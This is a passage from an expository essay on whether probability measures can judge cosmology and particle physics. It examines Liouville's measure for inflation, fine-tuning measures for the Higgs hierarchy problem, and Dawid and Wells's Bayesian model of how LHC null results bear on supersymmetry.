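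The answer also changes with the number of ripples included. Schiffrin and Wald calculate that with n density ripples and twice as many gravitational waves, the late-time probability of N e-folds falls from e^(−3N) to about e^(−(3+7n)N). For sixty e-folds, including one density ripple and two gravitational waves lowers the probability from about 10⁻⁷⁸ to 10⁻²⁶⁰. In the early-time calculation, including ripples raises a probability that was already close to 1. Both results also depend on how small a ripple must be for the universe to count as nearly uniform.

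McCoy objects to avoiding ripples by considering only uniform universes, because probabilities within a restricted family have to agree with those for the whole space of possibilities. Exactly uniform universes are almost certainly a negligible part of that space, so a measure that looks natural for them may give no information about nearly uniform universes.

### Reasoning backwards

Carroll and Tam start from the later universe and estimate what probably came before. Schiffrin and Wald argue that Liouville's measure gives wrong answers when used this way. Their example is a glass of water that contains a small ice cube at noon and has been left alone for the past minute. The cube was obviously larger a minute ago. But the laws governing the molecules work equally well in both directions of time, so in most of the states that fit what we see at noon, the cube is smaller both a minute later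 and a minute earlier. Counting states therefore correctly predicts that the cube will shrink, but wrongly implies that it grew during the minute before noon.

It gets the past wrong because entropy, a measure of disorder, was lower in the past, and states with low-entropy pasts are extremely rare among those that fit the present. Likewise, most of the volume that fits today's universe belongs to histories that began in chaos and became smooth by chance. Carroll and Tam don't believe that our universe had such a history either. They take the tiny probability to show that its history was not drawn at random from the measure, so some theory of initial conditions has to explain that history.

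The objection doesn't affect Carroll and Tam's more limited claim about inflation. By Liouville's theorem, the set of states that resemble our present universe has the same volume at every earlier time, whatever happened in between. Inflation can change which early states lead to a universe like ours, but it can't increase their total volume. Carroll and Tam think this holds even if inflation is eternal and produces endless new universes. They still see a use for inflation, because it can start from a smooth patch about as wide as the Planck length, which a theory of initial conditions might produce more easily than a large one.

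Schiffrin and Wald would rather test ideas about the past by their predictions. For example, physicists assume that the early universe was hot and nearly uniform, calculate how much helium and other light elements it should have made, and compare the result with observations. In Bayesian terms, the measure helps determine the probability of the data under a hypothesis about the early universe. Schiffrin and Wald would judge the hypothesis's prior plausibility by its simplicity and elegance, not by the measure.

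### Is a volume a probability?

McCoy requires any probability distribution over universes to be well defined, physically interpretable, and justifiable. Infinite volumes and infinitely many dimensions already make the first requirement hard to meet.

For the second, he asks where the randomness is. General relativity is essentially deterministic, so chance could only have entered when the universe got its initial state. Critics often picture a blindfolded creator throwing a dart at a board of possible universes, with Liouville's measure setting the size of each region. Schiffrin and Wald call this "an unsupported hypothesis", and Curiel thinks even that description is too generous. Gibbons and Turok, who present their measure as an unbiased estimate of our ignorance, admit they have no argument that it is unique or even physically relevant.

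Observation can't justify choosing one distribution over another, because we have only one universe to observe. Every distribution that gives it some probability fits that observation equally well, including the one that gives it a probability of 1. The principle of indifference can't justify a choice either, because no uniform probability distribution exists over an infinite volume. McCoy concludes that no probability measure has an acceptable justification if there is a single universe and it obeys classical physics. He leaves open whether quantum gravity or a multiverse could provide a justification.

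His argument is strongest if the probabilities are chances. A Bayesian could answer that a credence doesn't require anyone to throw a dart. Barnes and the philosopher Hans Halvorson disagree over a simple version of this question. Halvorson imagines an urn with 1 yellow ball and 99 purple ones. The yellow ball is 1% of the contents, but the chance of drawing it depends on how someone draws, so it need not be 1%. In the same way, life-permitting universes could occupy a tiny part of the space of possibilities without being improbable. Barnes replies that the probability in question is a credence, not a chance, and that someone who knows what is in the urn but nothing about how the ball is drawn should have a credence of 1% in yellow.

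Barnes is right about the urn, provided we accept indifference between the balls. This is easy to accept because the urn contains a definite number of separate objects and we have no reason to treat them differently. For the universe, Liouville's measure similarly specifies which regions of possible states count as equal in size. But a credence of 1% also requires knowing that there are 100 balls in total. For inflation, the measure is like an urn with infinitely many balls of each colour, where the share of yellow ones depends on the order in which we count them.

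## Is a finely tuned theory an improbable one?

Liouville's measure gives no prior for constants such as the mass of the Higgs boson. Particle physicists have still judged theories for decades by how finely their constants must be adjusted to match observation. The usual measure of this fine-tuning contains no probabilities, yet physicists often take a high score to mean that a theory is improbable.

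### The hierarchy problem

The Higgs boson has a mass of 125 GeV (a GeV is a thousand MeV), about sixteen orders of magnitude below the Planck scale. In quantum theory, a particle's measured mass includes corrections from its interactions with other fields, even in empty space. For the Higgs boson, these corrections seem to grow with Λ, the highest energy at which the theory still holds. Wells (2018), in *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories*, writes the result as

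$$m_H^2=m_0^2+c\Lambda^2$$

Here m₀² is the parameter in the theory's equations, and c is a number not much smaller than 1. Experiments measure only the sum. If the Standard Model holds up to the Planck scale, cΛ² is about 10³² times larger than m_H², so m₀² must be negative and cancel it almost exactly. The magnitudes of these two terms, which have no known connection, would have to agree in roughly their first 32 digits. The hierarchy problem is the lack of an explanation for this apparent coincidence.

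The electron is also very light, but it doesn't have the same problem. Profumo (2026) explains why in *What Naturalness Measures*, using a rule that Gerard 't Hooft proposed in 1980. A small parameter needs no delicate cancellation if setting it to zero would give the theory an extra symmetry. Setting the electron's mass to zero does this, so the quantum corrections to the mass are proportional to the mass itself. No symmetry of the Standard Model protects the Higgs mass in this way.

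Supersymmetry would remove most of the correction. It gives every known particle a superpartner whose contribution cancels the particle's own. The cancellation would be complete if each particle and its superpartner had equal masses, but experiments would have found such light superpartners long ago. The heavier the superpartners are, the more of the correction remains, and the theory then needs some fine-tuning of its own.

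The hierarchy problem can be stated without probabilities. Profumo describes the philosopher Porter Williams's account, in which low-energy physics should not depend on the details of physics at much higher energies. The Higgs mass seems to violate this expectation, which would be puzzling even if nobody could say how improbable it was. But calling a tuned theory implausible is a claim about credence, which needs a prior.

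### Measuring sensitivity

The standard measure of fine-tuning dates from the 1980s, and Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice made it popular. For a parameter x and an observable quantity O, it is

$$\Delta=\left|\frac{x}{O}\,\frac{\partial O}{\partial x}\right|$$

If Δ is 10, changing x by 1% changes O by about 10%. When a theory has several parameters, physicists usually report the largest Δ. Barbieri and Giudice took 10 as the limit for a natural theory, though later authors have allowed up to 100. For the squared Higgs mass and the parameter m₀², Δ is about 10³².

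The fine-tuning measure Δ depends on which quantities we treat as the theory's parameters. In one dark-matter model that Profumo examines, changing this choice alters Δ by a factor of forty.

A high Δ also need not indicate a coincidence. Anderson and Castaño (1995), in *Measures of Fine Tuning*, point out that the proton's mass has a Δ of about 100 or more with respect to the strength of the strong force at the Planck scale. No large numbers cancel to make the proton light. Its mass depends exponentially on the strength of the force, and it would have been just as sensitive if it had come out much heavier. Anderson and Castaño therefore divide Δ by its average over the values the parameter could have had:

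$$\gamma=\frac{\Delta}{\bar{\Delta}}$$

A large γ means that the observable is much more sensitive than average at the parameter's actual value. To calculate the average, we need a range for the parameter and a weight for each value in it, which together amount to a prior. Anderson and Castaño acknowledge this and call the choice "theoretical license".

They applied the correction to an example of supersymmetry in which the observable was the mass of the Z boson, one of the carriers of the weak force.

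| Parameter | Δ | γ, flat prior | γ, logarithmic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common mass of the force carriers' superpartners | 50.8 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Common mass of the spinless particles | 21.8 | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Strength of the strong force | 209 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Top quark's coupling to the Higgs field | 32.5 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

The original measure makes the strength of the strong force look by far the most finely tuned of the four parameters. After the correction, all four have similar scores, and the choice of prior hardly matters.

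The result is this stable partly because Anderson and Castaño had a physical reason for their ranges. They included only values for which the weak force and electromagnetism separate in the right way. Without such a reason, the choice of range can determine whether something looks finely tuned. Suppose the strong force has a coupling of 0.5 at the Planck scale. If the coupling could have been anything up to 1, their formulas for the proton give a γ of 2 with the flat prior and 1.3 with the logarithmic one. If it could have been anything up to 5, the formulas give 250 and 33, and the proton looks finely tuned again. *Focus Point Supersymmetry* accepts the correction in principle but warns that choosing the averaging region adds subjectivity.

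According to *Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?* (2009), Anderson and Castaño were careful to speak only of the "likelihood" of parameters, but Alessandro Strumia and his colleagues soon called 1/Δ a probability. Very simple models show that whether it is one depends on the prior.

### The difference of two numbers

In *Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism* (2018), Wells reduces the hierarchy problem to y = x₁ − x₂. The two inputs represent the large terms that nearly cancel, and y represents the squared Higgs mass. Each input has an independent flat prior from 0 to 1. The density of y is then

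$$f(y)=1-|y|$$

between −1 and 1. It is highest at y = 0, because more pairs of inputs have a difference near zero than near any other value. A small y therefore seems to be the most probable result. But the probability that y lies within ξ of zero is 2ξ − ξ², or about 2ξ when ξ is small. For the Higgs boson, ξ is about 10⁻³², so a small y also seems to be extraordinarily improbable.

Both calculations are correct. The density shows where an interval of fixed width is most likely to contain y. An interval of width 0.01 has a probability of 1% if centred on zero and 0.5% if centred on 0.5. The probability of about 2ξ is how often y would be at least as close to zero as the value we observed. It resembles a p-value and likewise depends on which results we count as extreme.

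Wells notes that we need a reason to measure closeness to zero rather than to some other number. For the Higgs boson, the reason is that zero separates universes where the Higgs field has a nonzero strength in empty space from those where it does not. Physicists could have identified this boundary without knowing the measured mass. But we can't infer anything from the low probability of a tiny interval drawn around whatever value we happen to observe.

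A small y is strong evidence against Wells's model only if some credible rival theory makes small values much more probable. Suppose the rival makes y a free parameter with a flat prior from −1 to 1. Its density at zero is 0.5, half that of Wells's model, so a precise measurement near zero favours Wells's model by 2 to 1. If the rival instead gives the size of y a logarithmic prior from 10⁻³⁶ to 1, a measured size of 10⁻³² favours the rival by about 6 × 10²⁹ to 1.

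Wells's other paper connects the model to Δ. If we add the sensitivities to the two inputs, the total is

$$F=\frac{x_1+x_2}{|x_1-x_2|}$$

The pairs of inputs with a sensitivity above F fill a narrow wedge around the line x₁ = x₂, and the wedge covers 2/(F+1) of the square of possible pairs. A sensitivity above 100 therefore has a probability of about 2%. Wells stresses that no single point in the wedge is less probable than a point elsewhere, but the wedge as a whole is small. Its share of the square stays the same if both inputs can go up to 1,000 instead of 1, whereas the probability that y lies within a fixed distance of zero would fall. In this model, then, high sensitivity is improbable.

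### A power of one number

In Wells's other example, y = xⁿ, Anderson and Castaño's measure of fine-tuning does not track probability. The sensitivity of y to x is n, whatever the value of x, so dividing by the average sensitivity gives 1 for every n, and none of these models counts as finely tuned. But if x has a flat prior from 0 to 1, the probability that y is below ξ is ξ^(1/n), which depends strongly on n.

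| n | Sensitivity | Corrected sensitivity | Probability that y is below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 93% |

The more sensitive models make a small y likely, because a number below 1 raised to a high power is nearly always tiny.

A low sensitivity can also accompany a low probability. With n = 2, the sensitivity is 2, but a y of 10⁻⁸ requires an x of 10⁻⁴, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Profumo gives a real example, a model in which dark matter consists of light particles called axions. The amount of dark matter has a sensitivity of about 2, but he argues that the model can require improbable values under any reasonable prior.

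Sensitivity also changes if we express the observable differently. Wells points out that it falls to 1 if we use the nth root of y instead of y. The probabilities don't change, because the nth root of y is below the nth root of 0.001 exactly when y is below 0.001.

Profumo concludes that the tuning number is partly an artefact of how we describe a theory. He thinks the objective part is the type of dependence, such as whether the observable varies as a power of the parameter or exponentially. That may be right, but he says this part is independent of any prior, so we can't use it to judge how improbable a theory is.

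### A prior that is flat at only one energy

Even a firm decision to use a flat prior leaves a question open, because many of the constants in particle physics change with energy. The coupling g, which sets the strength of the strong force, is smaller in high-energy collisions than in low-energy ones. Wells uses the approximate relation

$$g(Q)=\frac{g_H}{\sqrt{1-b\,g_H^2\ln(M_H/Q)}}$$

where g_H is the coupling at a high energy M_H, Q is a lower energy and b is 7/8π², or about 0.089.

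He gives the coupling a flat prior from 0 to 0.6 at 10¹⁵ GeV and works out the resulting prior at 91 GeV, the mass of the Z boson. There the range is roughly 0 to 3.5, but the prior is no longer flat. Small couplings barely change as the energy falls, while large ones grow rapidly and spread over most of the range. As a result, the lowest tenth of the range contains half the probability.

The measured coupling at the Z mass is about 1.2. The probability of a value at least this large is about 9% under Wells's prior and about 66% under a prior that is flat at the Z mass instead. The strong force might therefore seem surprisingly strong under the first prior, but it would not under the second.

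Converting the coupling from one energy to another is an ordinary change of variable, so there is no contradiction here. The difficulty is deciding at which energy the prior should be flat. Anderson and Castaño specify their parameters at the highest energy where the theory applies, which makes sense if a deeper theory sets the values there. But nobody knows what that energy is, or whether the deeper theory would produce a flat distribution.

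The upper limit is also a problem. If the flat prior at 10¹⁵ GeV extended to 3.5 instead of 0.6, 83% of the probability would lie in couplings that become infinite before reaching the Z mass. Wells takes this as a reason to doubt that a flat prior extends to very large couplings at high energy.

### Sensitivity as part of a marginal likelihood

Bayesian naturalness starts with a prior and derives a penalty for fine-tuning from it. Fowlie and Herrera (2024), in *Precise interpretations of traditional fine-tuning measures*, give a short derivation. Suppose a theory T predicts the Z mass M from a parameter φ, with its other parameters held fixed. By the rule for changing variables, the prior density for M is

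$$p(M|T)=\frac{p(\varphi|T)}{|dM/d\varphi|}$$

A steep dependence of M on φ spreads the same probability over more values of M, so each of them gets less. Since the Z mass is known very precisely, this density at the measured value is in effect the theory's marginal likelihood. If φ has a logarithmic prior from a to b, the result is

$$p(M|T)=\frac{1}{M\ln(b/a)}\times\frac{1}{\Delta}$$

An untuned theory in which M is itself the free parameter, with the same logarithmic prior, has a Δ of 1. The Bayes factor favouring this theory over T therefore equals T's Δ. If the two theories began at even odds, a Δ of 100 for T reduces the credence in T to about 1%.

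So Strumia's reading of 1/Δ as a probability can be correct, but only with this prior and this rival. Fowlie and Herrera say that they don't necessarily recommend the logarithmic prior and use it to show what the traditional measure means. A flat prior gives a different penalty. In supersymmetry, the Z mass satisfies approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}M_Z^2=A-\mu^2$$

where A depends on the superpartners' masses and μ is a separate mass parameter. If μ is 645 GeV, its Δ is 100. If we give both theories flat priors with the same range, the Bayes factor is the plain derivative, which is only 14, and the credence in T falls to 7% instead of 1%.

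The choice of parameter matters even more. Fowlie and Herrera examine a standard test case of supersymmetry in which Δ is about 20 for μ but more than 1,000 for the mass of the gluino, the superpartner of the particle that carries the strong force. The penalty depends on which of the two we treat as unknown and which as given.

These calculations apply to one point in the parameter space, with all but one parameter fixed. *The Hierarchy Problem* (2020) notes that some corners of supersymmetry's parameter space still have a low Δ after searches at the Large Hadron Collider. A measure evaluated only in those corners doesn't reflect how much of the rest the searches have ruled out. For a whole theory, Fichet shows that the marginal likelihood contains the average of 1/C over all the points that fit the data, where C is a combined sensitivity. C measures the response to percentage changes in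 the parameters, as Δ does, if the priors are logarithmic, and to absolute changes if they are flat.

Fichet then compares the Standard Model, taken to hold up to the Planck scale, with a theory that removes the large corrections above 100 TeV. The Bayes factor favours the new theory by about 10²⁶ to 1. This figure assumes that the two theories have similar priors for the parameter that controls the cancellation, and that neither prior puts extra probability near an exact cancellation. The gap between the electroweak and Planck scales is far less improbable under a logarithmic measure such as Dawid and Wells's.

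### A supersymmetry scan with two priors

The same issue affects attempts to find the most probable version of supersymmetry. Physicists scan its parameter space by computer, compare the predictions at each point with the data, and map where the probability is concentrated. Trotta, Feroz and colleagues did this in *The impact of priors and observables on parameter inferences* (2008), shortly before the LHC began taking data. They used the constrained minimal supersymmetric Standard Model, which reduces supersymmetry to a few parameters. Two of these are m₀, a common mass for the spinless superpartners at very high energy, and m₁/₂, a common mass for the superpartners of the force carriers.

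The scan used two priors over the same range, 50 GeV to 4 TeV for both masses. One was flat in the masses and the other was logarithmic. The probability that both masses are above 1 TeV is 58% under the flat prior and 10% under the logarithmic prior.

The data did not remove this difference. The flat prior gave more weight to the focus-point region, where m₀ is large but Δ for μ stays low. The logarithmic prior moved weight towards low masses. Measurements of a rare decay of the bottom quark favoured a large m₀, and the preference for low masses came almost entirely from the prior combined with a disputed measurement of the muon's magnetism. Trotta and colleagues advise suspending judgement in such cases until better data arrive, unless there is a strong physical reason for a particular prior.

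They also tried the profile likelihood, which scores each mass by its best-fitting point instead of an average. This doesn't depend on a prior in principle, but the computer samples only some points and the prior influences which ones, so a scan can miss a small region that fits well. Three years later, *Dark Matter Searches* (2011) reported that plausible priors still led to different conclusions, although new results from a dark-matter detector had reduced the problem.

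Some of the 2008 conclusions held for both priors. One was that the LHC had very good prospects of finding both the gluino and a Higgs boson. The LHC has since found a Higgs boson but no gluino. Agreement between the two priors shows that a conclusion doesn't depend on which of them is used, but both scans assumed that this version of supersymmetry was true.

Physicists also disagree about whether the penalty for fine-tuning belongs in such a scan. The usual parameters are defined with the Z mass fixed at its measured value, so a flat prior over them ignores how much tuning that value required. If we start with a prior over μ instead, the factor 1/Δ appears automatically. Fichet supports including it, provided that the sensitivity matches the prior. Trotta and colleagues would rather have the result depend on the data than on theoretical prejudice built into the prior. Their caution is reasonable,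 but leaving the factor out is also a choice of prior, because it treats finely tuned points as no less probable than the rest. Farmer (2014), in *Epistemic probability and naturalness in global fits of supersymmetric models*, says that when priors matter this much, we can either isolate the part of the analysis that doesn't depend on them or work out very carefully what they should be.

### Wells's three positions

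Wells sorts opinions about naturalness by what they imply about the probability of landing in the finely tuned wedge. The extreme pro-naturalness position assumes a definite prior. With a flat prior, for example, a sensitivity above 1,000 has a probability of 0.2%, so on this view a correct theory should never have one that high. The extreme anti-naturalness position is that nobody can estimate the probability, so fine-tuning is not evidence for or against a theory. Wells favours the moderate position, that the true distribution is usually not very different from a flat one, so most finely tuned theories are improbable but a few may be correct.

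Wells rejects the extreme pro-naturalness position because it requires more certainty about the prior than anyone has. He finds the anti-naturalness position, a version of which Hossenfelder defends, harder to refute. But he objects that if we can't assign probabilities to regions of parameter space, an experiment that excludes nearly all of a theory's range doesn't make the theory less plausible as long as one point survives, so physicists could never call a theory "almost ruled out".

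The sceptic can avoid part of this problem. Wells describes the sceptic as treating every surviving theory as equally likely, but assigning equal probabilities is itself a choice of prior. A consistent sceptic would decline to compare the theories at all. That sceptic still couldn't say that a failed search has made a theory less credible, which most physicists want to be able to say.

In support of the moderate position, Wells argues that the exact prior matters less as the tuning becomes more extreme. If the wedge covers 2 × 10⁻³² of the square, the prior density there would have to be about 10³⁰ times that of a flat prior to give the wedge even a 2% probability. He thinks such a sharp peak would need an explanation from some deeper principle.

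This argument doesn't depend much on whether each input has a flat or a logarithmic prior. Switching from flat priors to logarithmic ones between 0.001 and 1 lowers the probability of a sensitivity above 100 from 2% to 0.6%. The argument depends far more on the assumption that the two inputs are independent, because a deeper theory that links them could make them nearly cancel every time. For the Higgs boson, the tiny probability therefore counts against the Standard Model combined with the assumption that m₀² and cΛ² are unrelated. Someone who finds the cancellation incredible can still accept the Standard Model's equations at the energies where experiments have tested them, and give more credence to an undiscovered connection between the two terms. Supersymmetry is one proposal for such a connection, and it has the advantage of predicting new particles that a collider might find.

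## How much should the Large Hadron Collider have lowered belief in supersymmetry?

Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN to find superpartners soon after it started. According to an account on Physics Forums, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek bet $1,000 that someone would detect them by July 2015. The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012 but has not found a superpartner.

Dawid and Wells built a Bayesian model of how much the Large Hadron Collider's results should have changed a physicist's credence in supersymmetry. Their paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2025, and a 2024 preprint gives the model's inputs and results in full. They wanted the credence itself, not just a Bayes factor comparing supersymmetry with a named rival, so they also had to assign probabilities to explanations that nobody has thought of.

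### What the searches have excluded

Constantin, Kraml and Mahmoudi (2025), in *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry*, put the strongest mass limits at about 2.4 TeV for gluinos and most squarks (the superpartners of quarks), 1.3 TeV for the top squark, and 1 TeV for the superpartners of the Higgs bosons and of the carriers of the electromagnetic and weak forces. These limits are somewhat lower than the round figure of 3 TeV that Dawid and Wells use.

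Searches published in 2026 by ATLAS and CMS, the collaborations that run the LHC's two largest detectors, also found no superpartners. *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions* (ATLAS, 2026), which included data from 2022 and 2023, excluded some top squarks with masses up to 1.06 TeV. *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states* (CMS, 2026), published in November, excluded charginos, which are charged superpartners of the W and Higgs bosons, up to 1.12 TeV, and superpartners of electrons and muons up to 0.7 TeV. The LHC is now closed for an upgrade and should restart in 2030, according to *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation* (Conover, 2026).

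Physicists usually calculate these limits by assuming that only two or three new particles matter and that each decays in a simple way, so the limits are less general than they look. Constantin and colleagues report that in a fuller version of supersymmetry, with 19 free parameters, a gluino of 1 TeV or a top squark of 400 GeV could still have escaped detection. The fraction of this version's parameter space that the data have not ruled out depends on how physicists spread the points they test, so it too depends on a measure.

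### Why unification matters

In Dawid and Wells's model, most of the credence in supersymmetry comes from grand unification, another unconfirmed idea. In a grand unified theory (GUT), the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are a single force at very high energies and become distinct at lower energies, where the larger symmetry of that force is broken.

Two facts suggest unification. The known matter particles have exactly the charges needed to fill complete families of a larger symmetry, and the strengths of the three forces change with energy and come close together at very high energies. Without superpartners, the strengths are closest at about 10¹⁴ GeV but still differ noticeably. With superpartners near 1 TeV, they meet almost perfectly at about 10¹⁶ GeV. Evidence for unification is therefore indirect evidence for supersymmetry.

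The heavy particles of a GUT would let protons decay. The proton's lifetime is proportional to the fourth power of the unification energy, so raising that energy from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ GeV, as supersymmetry does, makes the proton live 100 million times longer. The failure to observe proton decay therefore counts more heavily against unification without supersymmetry than with it.

The Super-Kamiokande detector, a large tank of water in Japan, has recorded no proton decays. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺η and p → μ⁺η* (2024) puts the proton's lifetime above 1.4 × 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and an eta meson. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) puts it above 1.72 × 10³³ years for decay into a positron and an invisible massless particle. *Search for neutron decay into an antineutrino and a neutral kaon* (2025) raised the lower limit for that decay of neutrons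 in nuclei sixfold, to 7.8 × 10³² years. Dawid and Wells say that such results have hardly reduced confidence in supersymmetric grand unified theories, because those theories allow lifetimes far longer than the limits.

### Four hypotheses and six pieces of evidence

The model has four basic hypotheses: supersymmetry with unification, supersymmetry alone, unification alone, and neither. "Supersymmetry" here means a version that experiments could establish below roughly the TeV scale, or below 1,000 TeV for split supersymmetry, in which the spinless superpartners are much heavier than the others. Believing a hypothesis in this model means believing only that it fits all the data up to some energy, not that it is the final truth.

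Dawid and Wells assign each piece of evidence a probability under each hypothesis.

| Evidence | Neither | Supersymmetry only | Unification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles fit unified families | 0.032 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Force strengths converge | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The electroweak scale is 10¹⁶ times below the Planck scale | 10⁻⁶ | 1/32 | 10⁻⁶ | 1/32 |
| No proton decay seen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
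| Higgs mass below 150 GeV | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| No superpartners seen | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Several of these numbers depend on a measure. For the force strengths, Dawid and Wells asked how often three random values would converge by accident. They counted the strengths as converging if the three values of 1/g² differed by less than 0.42, which is about as close as they come without superpartners. (The coupling g sets the strength of a force.) If 1/g² has a flat prior from 0 to L, the probability that all three values lie within a distance w of each other is

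$$3\left(\frac{w}{L}\right)^2-2\left(\frac{w}{L}\right)^3$$

With w = 0.42, this is 0.5% for L = 10 and 4.7% for L = 3.2, the two results that Dawid and Wells report. They prefer L = 10 because physicists expect numbers without units to be within a factor of ten of 1. The smaller range ends exactly at the value the strengths have where they come closest to each other without superpartners, and Dawid and Wells see no reason for it to end there. They regard 0.5% as an upper bound and use 0.1% in the model.

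The formula describes three values drawn at one energy. Dawid and Wells require only that the strengths converge at some energy below the Planck scale, a condition that is easier to meet because the strengths change with energy at different rates. The true probability under their prior is therefore higher than 0.5%.

The choice of variable matters even more. Suppose g has a flat prior from 0.32, where 1/g² is about 10, to 3.5. Any g above 1.54 gives a 1/g² below 0.42, so the three couplings always count as converging when they all exceed 1.54. That happens 23% of the time, so the total chance of convergence is at least 23%. Very large couplings at high energy cause trouble at lower energies, as Wells found for the strong force. This is a reason not to take the prior too seriously, but it comes from physics rather than indifference.

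For the particle families, Dawid and Wells kept the known matter particles but changed their hypercharge, one kind of charge, to random whole numbers from −6 to 6. They found 62 sets of charges that give a mathematically consistent theory, and 2 of these fit a unified family. If all 62 are equally probable, the chance of a fit is 3.2%. They expect a wider range of charges to lower this figure, and they cite an independent estimate of about 1%.

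The choice of measure matters most for the gap between the electroweak and Planck scales. Without supersymmetry, a linear measure makes the gap extraordinarily improbable, and the 10⁻⁶ in the table is a placeholder for a tiny number. For ordinary supersymmetry they use the 1/16 that comes from a logarithmic measure. Split supersymmetry does little to explain the gap, and they give it half of supersymmetry's prior, so the overall figure is 1/32.

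### Unconceived alternatives and four physicists

An unconceived alternative is an explanation that nobody has thought of yet but must still receive some credence. For instance, the particles might fit unified families for a reason unrelated to unification. The model adds such an explanation for each fact that needs one. It also adds an alternative reason, known or unknown, for the light Higgs boson. If an explanation is correct, the fact it explains has a probability of 1.

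It also allows for the possibility that the logarithmic measure is right for the scale gap even without supersymmetry. The gap would then have a probability of 1/16 under every hypothesis, and naturalness would no longer favour supersymmetry. Each of these five additions can be present or absent, so the four basic hypotheses become 128.

Dawid and Wells assign starting credences to four imaginary physicists. They think that a new theory with no special support and no serious problems deserves a credence of 1% to 3%. Their optimist and neutral physicist start at 2.5%, then raise their credence in supersymmetry to 10% because of its mathematical appeal, its place in string theory and its ability to explain dark matter. The pessimist starts lower and stops at 5%.

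| Starting credence | Optimist | Neutral | Neutral, but doubtful of naturalness | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersymmetry | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Unification | 5% | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Unknown explanation of the particle families | 1.25% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Unknown explanation of the converging forces | 1.25% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Unknown explanation of the scale gap | 1.25% | 2.5% | 5% | 5% |
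| Logarithmic measure for the scale gap | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Another reason for a light Higgs boson | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An optimist here is someone who believes physicists have already found most of the good explanations. The optimist and the neutral physicist give supersymmetry the same prior and disagree only about what physicists may have missed.

The increase from 2.5% to 10% has a large effect, although Dawid and Wells don't derive it from a calculation. If the neutral physicist kept supersymmetry at 2.5%, the final credence would be 22% instead of 54%.

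### Before and after the collider

In the model, the neutral physicist gives the combination of supersymmetry and unification a prior of only 0.5%, which is 10% times 5%. But the combination predicts both the particle families and the converging forces. Together these facts favour it over the hypothesis of neither supersymmetry nor unification by about 700 to 1, even after we allow for unconceived explanations. Dawid and Wells therefore find that unification, not naturalness, is the strongest argument for supersymmetry.

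The first and last columns below show their results for supersymmetry, with or without unification. The middle columns come from running the model one step at a time.

| Physicist | Before the collider data | Scale gap no longer counted | Higgs mass added | Failed searches added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 82% | 65% | 75% | 61% |
| Neutral | 69% | 57% | 70% | 54% |
| Neutral, but doubtful of naturalness | 63% | 57% | 70% | 54% |
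| Pessimist | 22% | 18% | 33% | 19% |

Dawid and Wells stop counting the scale gap as evidence for supersymmetry once the searches have failed, because their model treats split supersymmetry as the only surviving kind. Split supersymmetry leaves the gap almost as surprising as it would be without supersymmetry. The gap and the failed searches are not independent evidence, because the searches ruled out the versions of supersymmetry that made the gap less surprising.

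Most of the neutral physicist's loss of credence comes from this change. The Higgs mass then raises the credence by about as much as the failed searches lower it, and for the pessimist the two together raise it slightly. In the Standard Model the Higgs boson could have weighed up to about 700 GeV, while supersymmetry requires it to weigh less than about 150 GeV. Dawid and Wells argue that anyone who counts the shrinking range of superpartner masses against supersymmetry should also count in its favour that it correctly restricted the Higgs mass.

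That is a fair demand for consistency, but it doesn't tell us how much the restriction should raise belief in supersymmetry. The squared Higgs mass is proportional to a free parameter λ, the strength of the Higgs field's interaction with itself. With a flat prior on the mass, the Standard Model gives a mass below 150 GeV a probability of 150/700, or 21%. With a flat prior on λ, the probability is the square of that, 4.6%. If we replace the table's 30% with 4.6% and leave everything else alone, the neutral physicist's credence ends at 61%, and the pessimist's rises from 22% to 31% over the whole period. For the pessimist, changing the variable is enough to turn the LHC results from evidence slightly against supersymmetry into evidence for it.

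### Why the scale gap counts for so little

We might expect a coincidence of one part in 10¹⁶ to overwhelm everything else in the model. It doesn't, because the probability of the gap has to include the chance of an unconceived explanation. For the optimist without supersymmetry, that probability is

$$0.0125+0.9875\left(0.125\times\tfrac{1}{16}+0.875\times10^{-6}\right)\approx0.020$$

The first term covers the possibility of an unknown explanation. If there isn't one, the logarithmic measure may still be right. Only the last term contains 10⁻⁶. With supersymmetry, 1/32 replaces that number and the total is 0.047. The Bayes factor in favour of supersymmetry is therefore only about 2.3, and it is 1.6 for the neutral physicist and 1.2 for the pessimist.

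Without the unknown explanation and the logarithmic measure, the factor would be about 31,000, and replacing 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻¹⁶ would raise it to 3 × 10¹⁴. When both are included, that replacement makes no visible difference. Even a theory that predicted the gap with certainty would gain a factor of only 50 for the optimist. Supersymmetry gains much less because it doesn't predict the gap either.

Dawid and Wells conclude that it hardly matters whether a theory is tuned to one part in 10⁴ or one part in 10¹⁶, since we should seldom assign a probability below 1% to an unknown explanation turning up. In an earlier talk, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Search for Low Energy Supersymmetry*, they say that fine-tuning is a problem for a theory only if we expect some credible theory to explain it. The explanation may also lie at much higher energies, in which case the finely tuned theory could still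 accurately describe everything we can measure.

The argument does limit how much evidence a large number can provide, but the model favors the unknown explanation too much by assuming that it would make a gap of 16 orders of magnitude certain. Before looking, we could have given 1.25% only to the existence of some unknown theory that determines the gap, and that theory might have predicted a gap of 3 orders of magnitude, or 10. Assuming that it predicts 16 is the same mistake as writing the data into a theory without lowering its prior. If we divide that 1.25% equally among 16 possible sizes, the optimist's Bayes factor rises from 2.3 to 4.2 and the neutral physicist's from 1.6 to 2.4. Both are still small because the possibility of a logarithmic measure also limits them.

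### How much depends on split supersymmetry?

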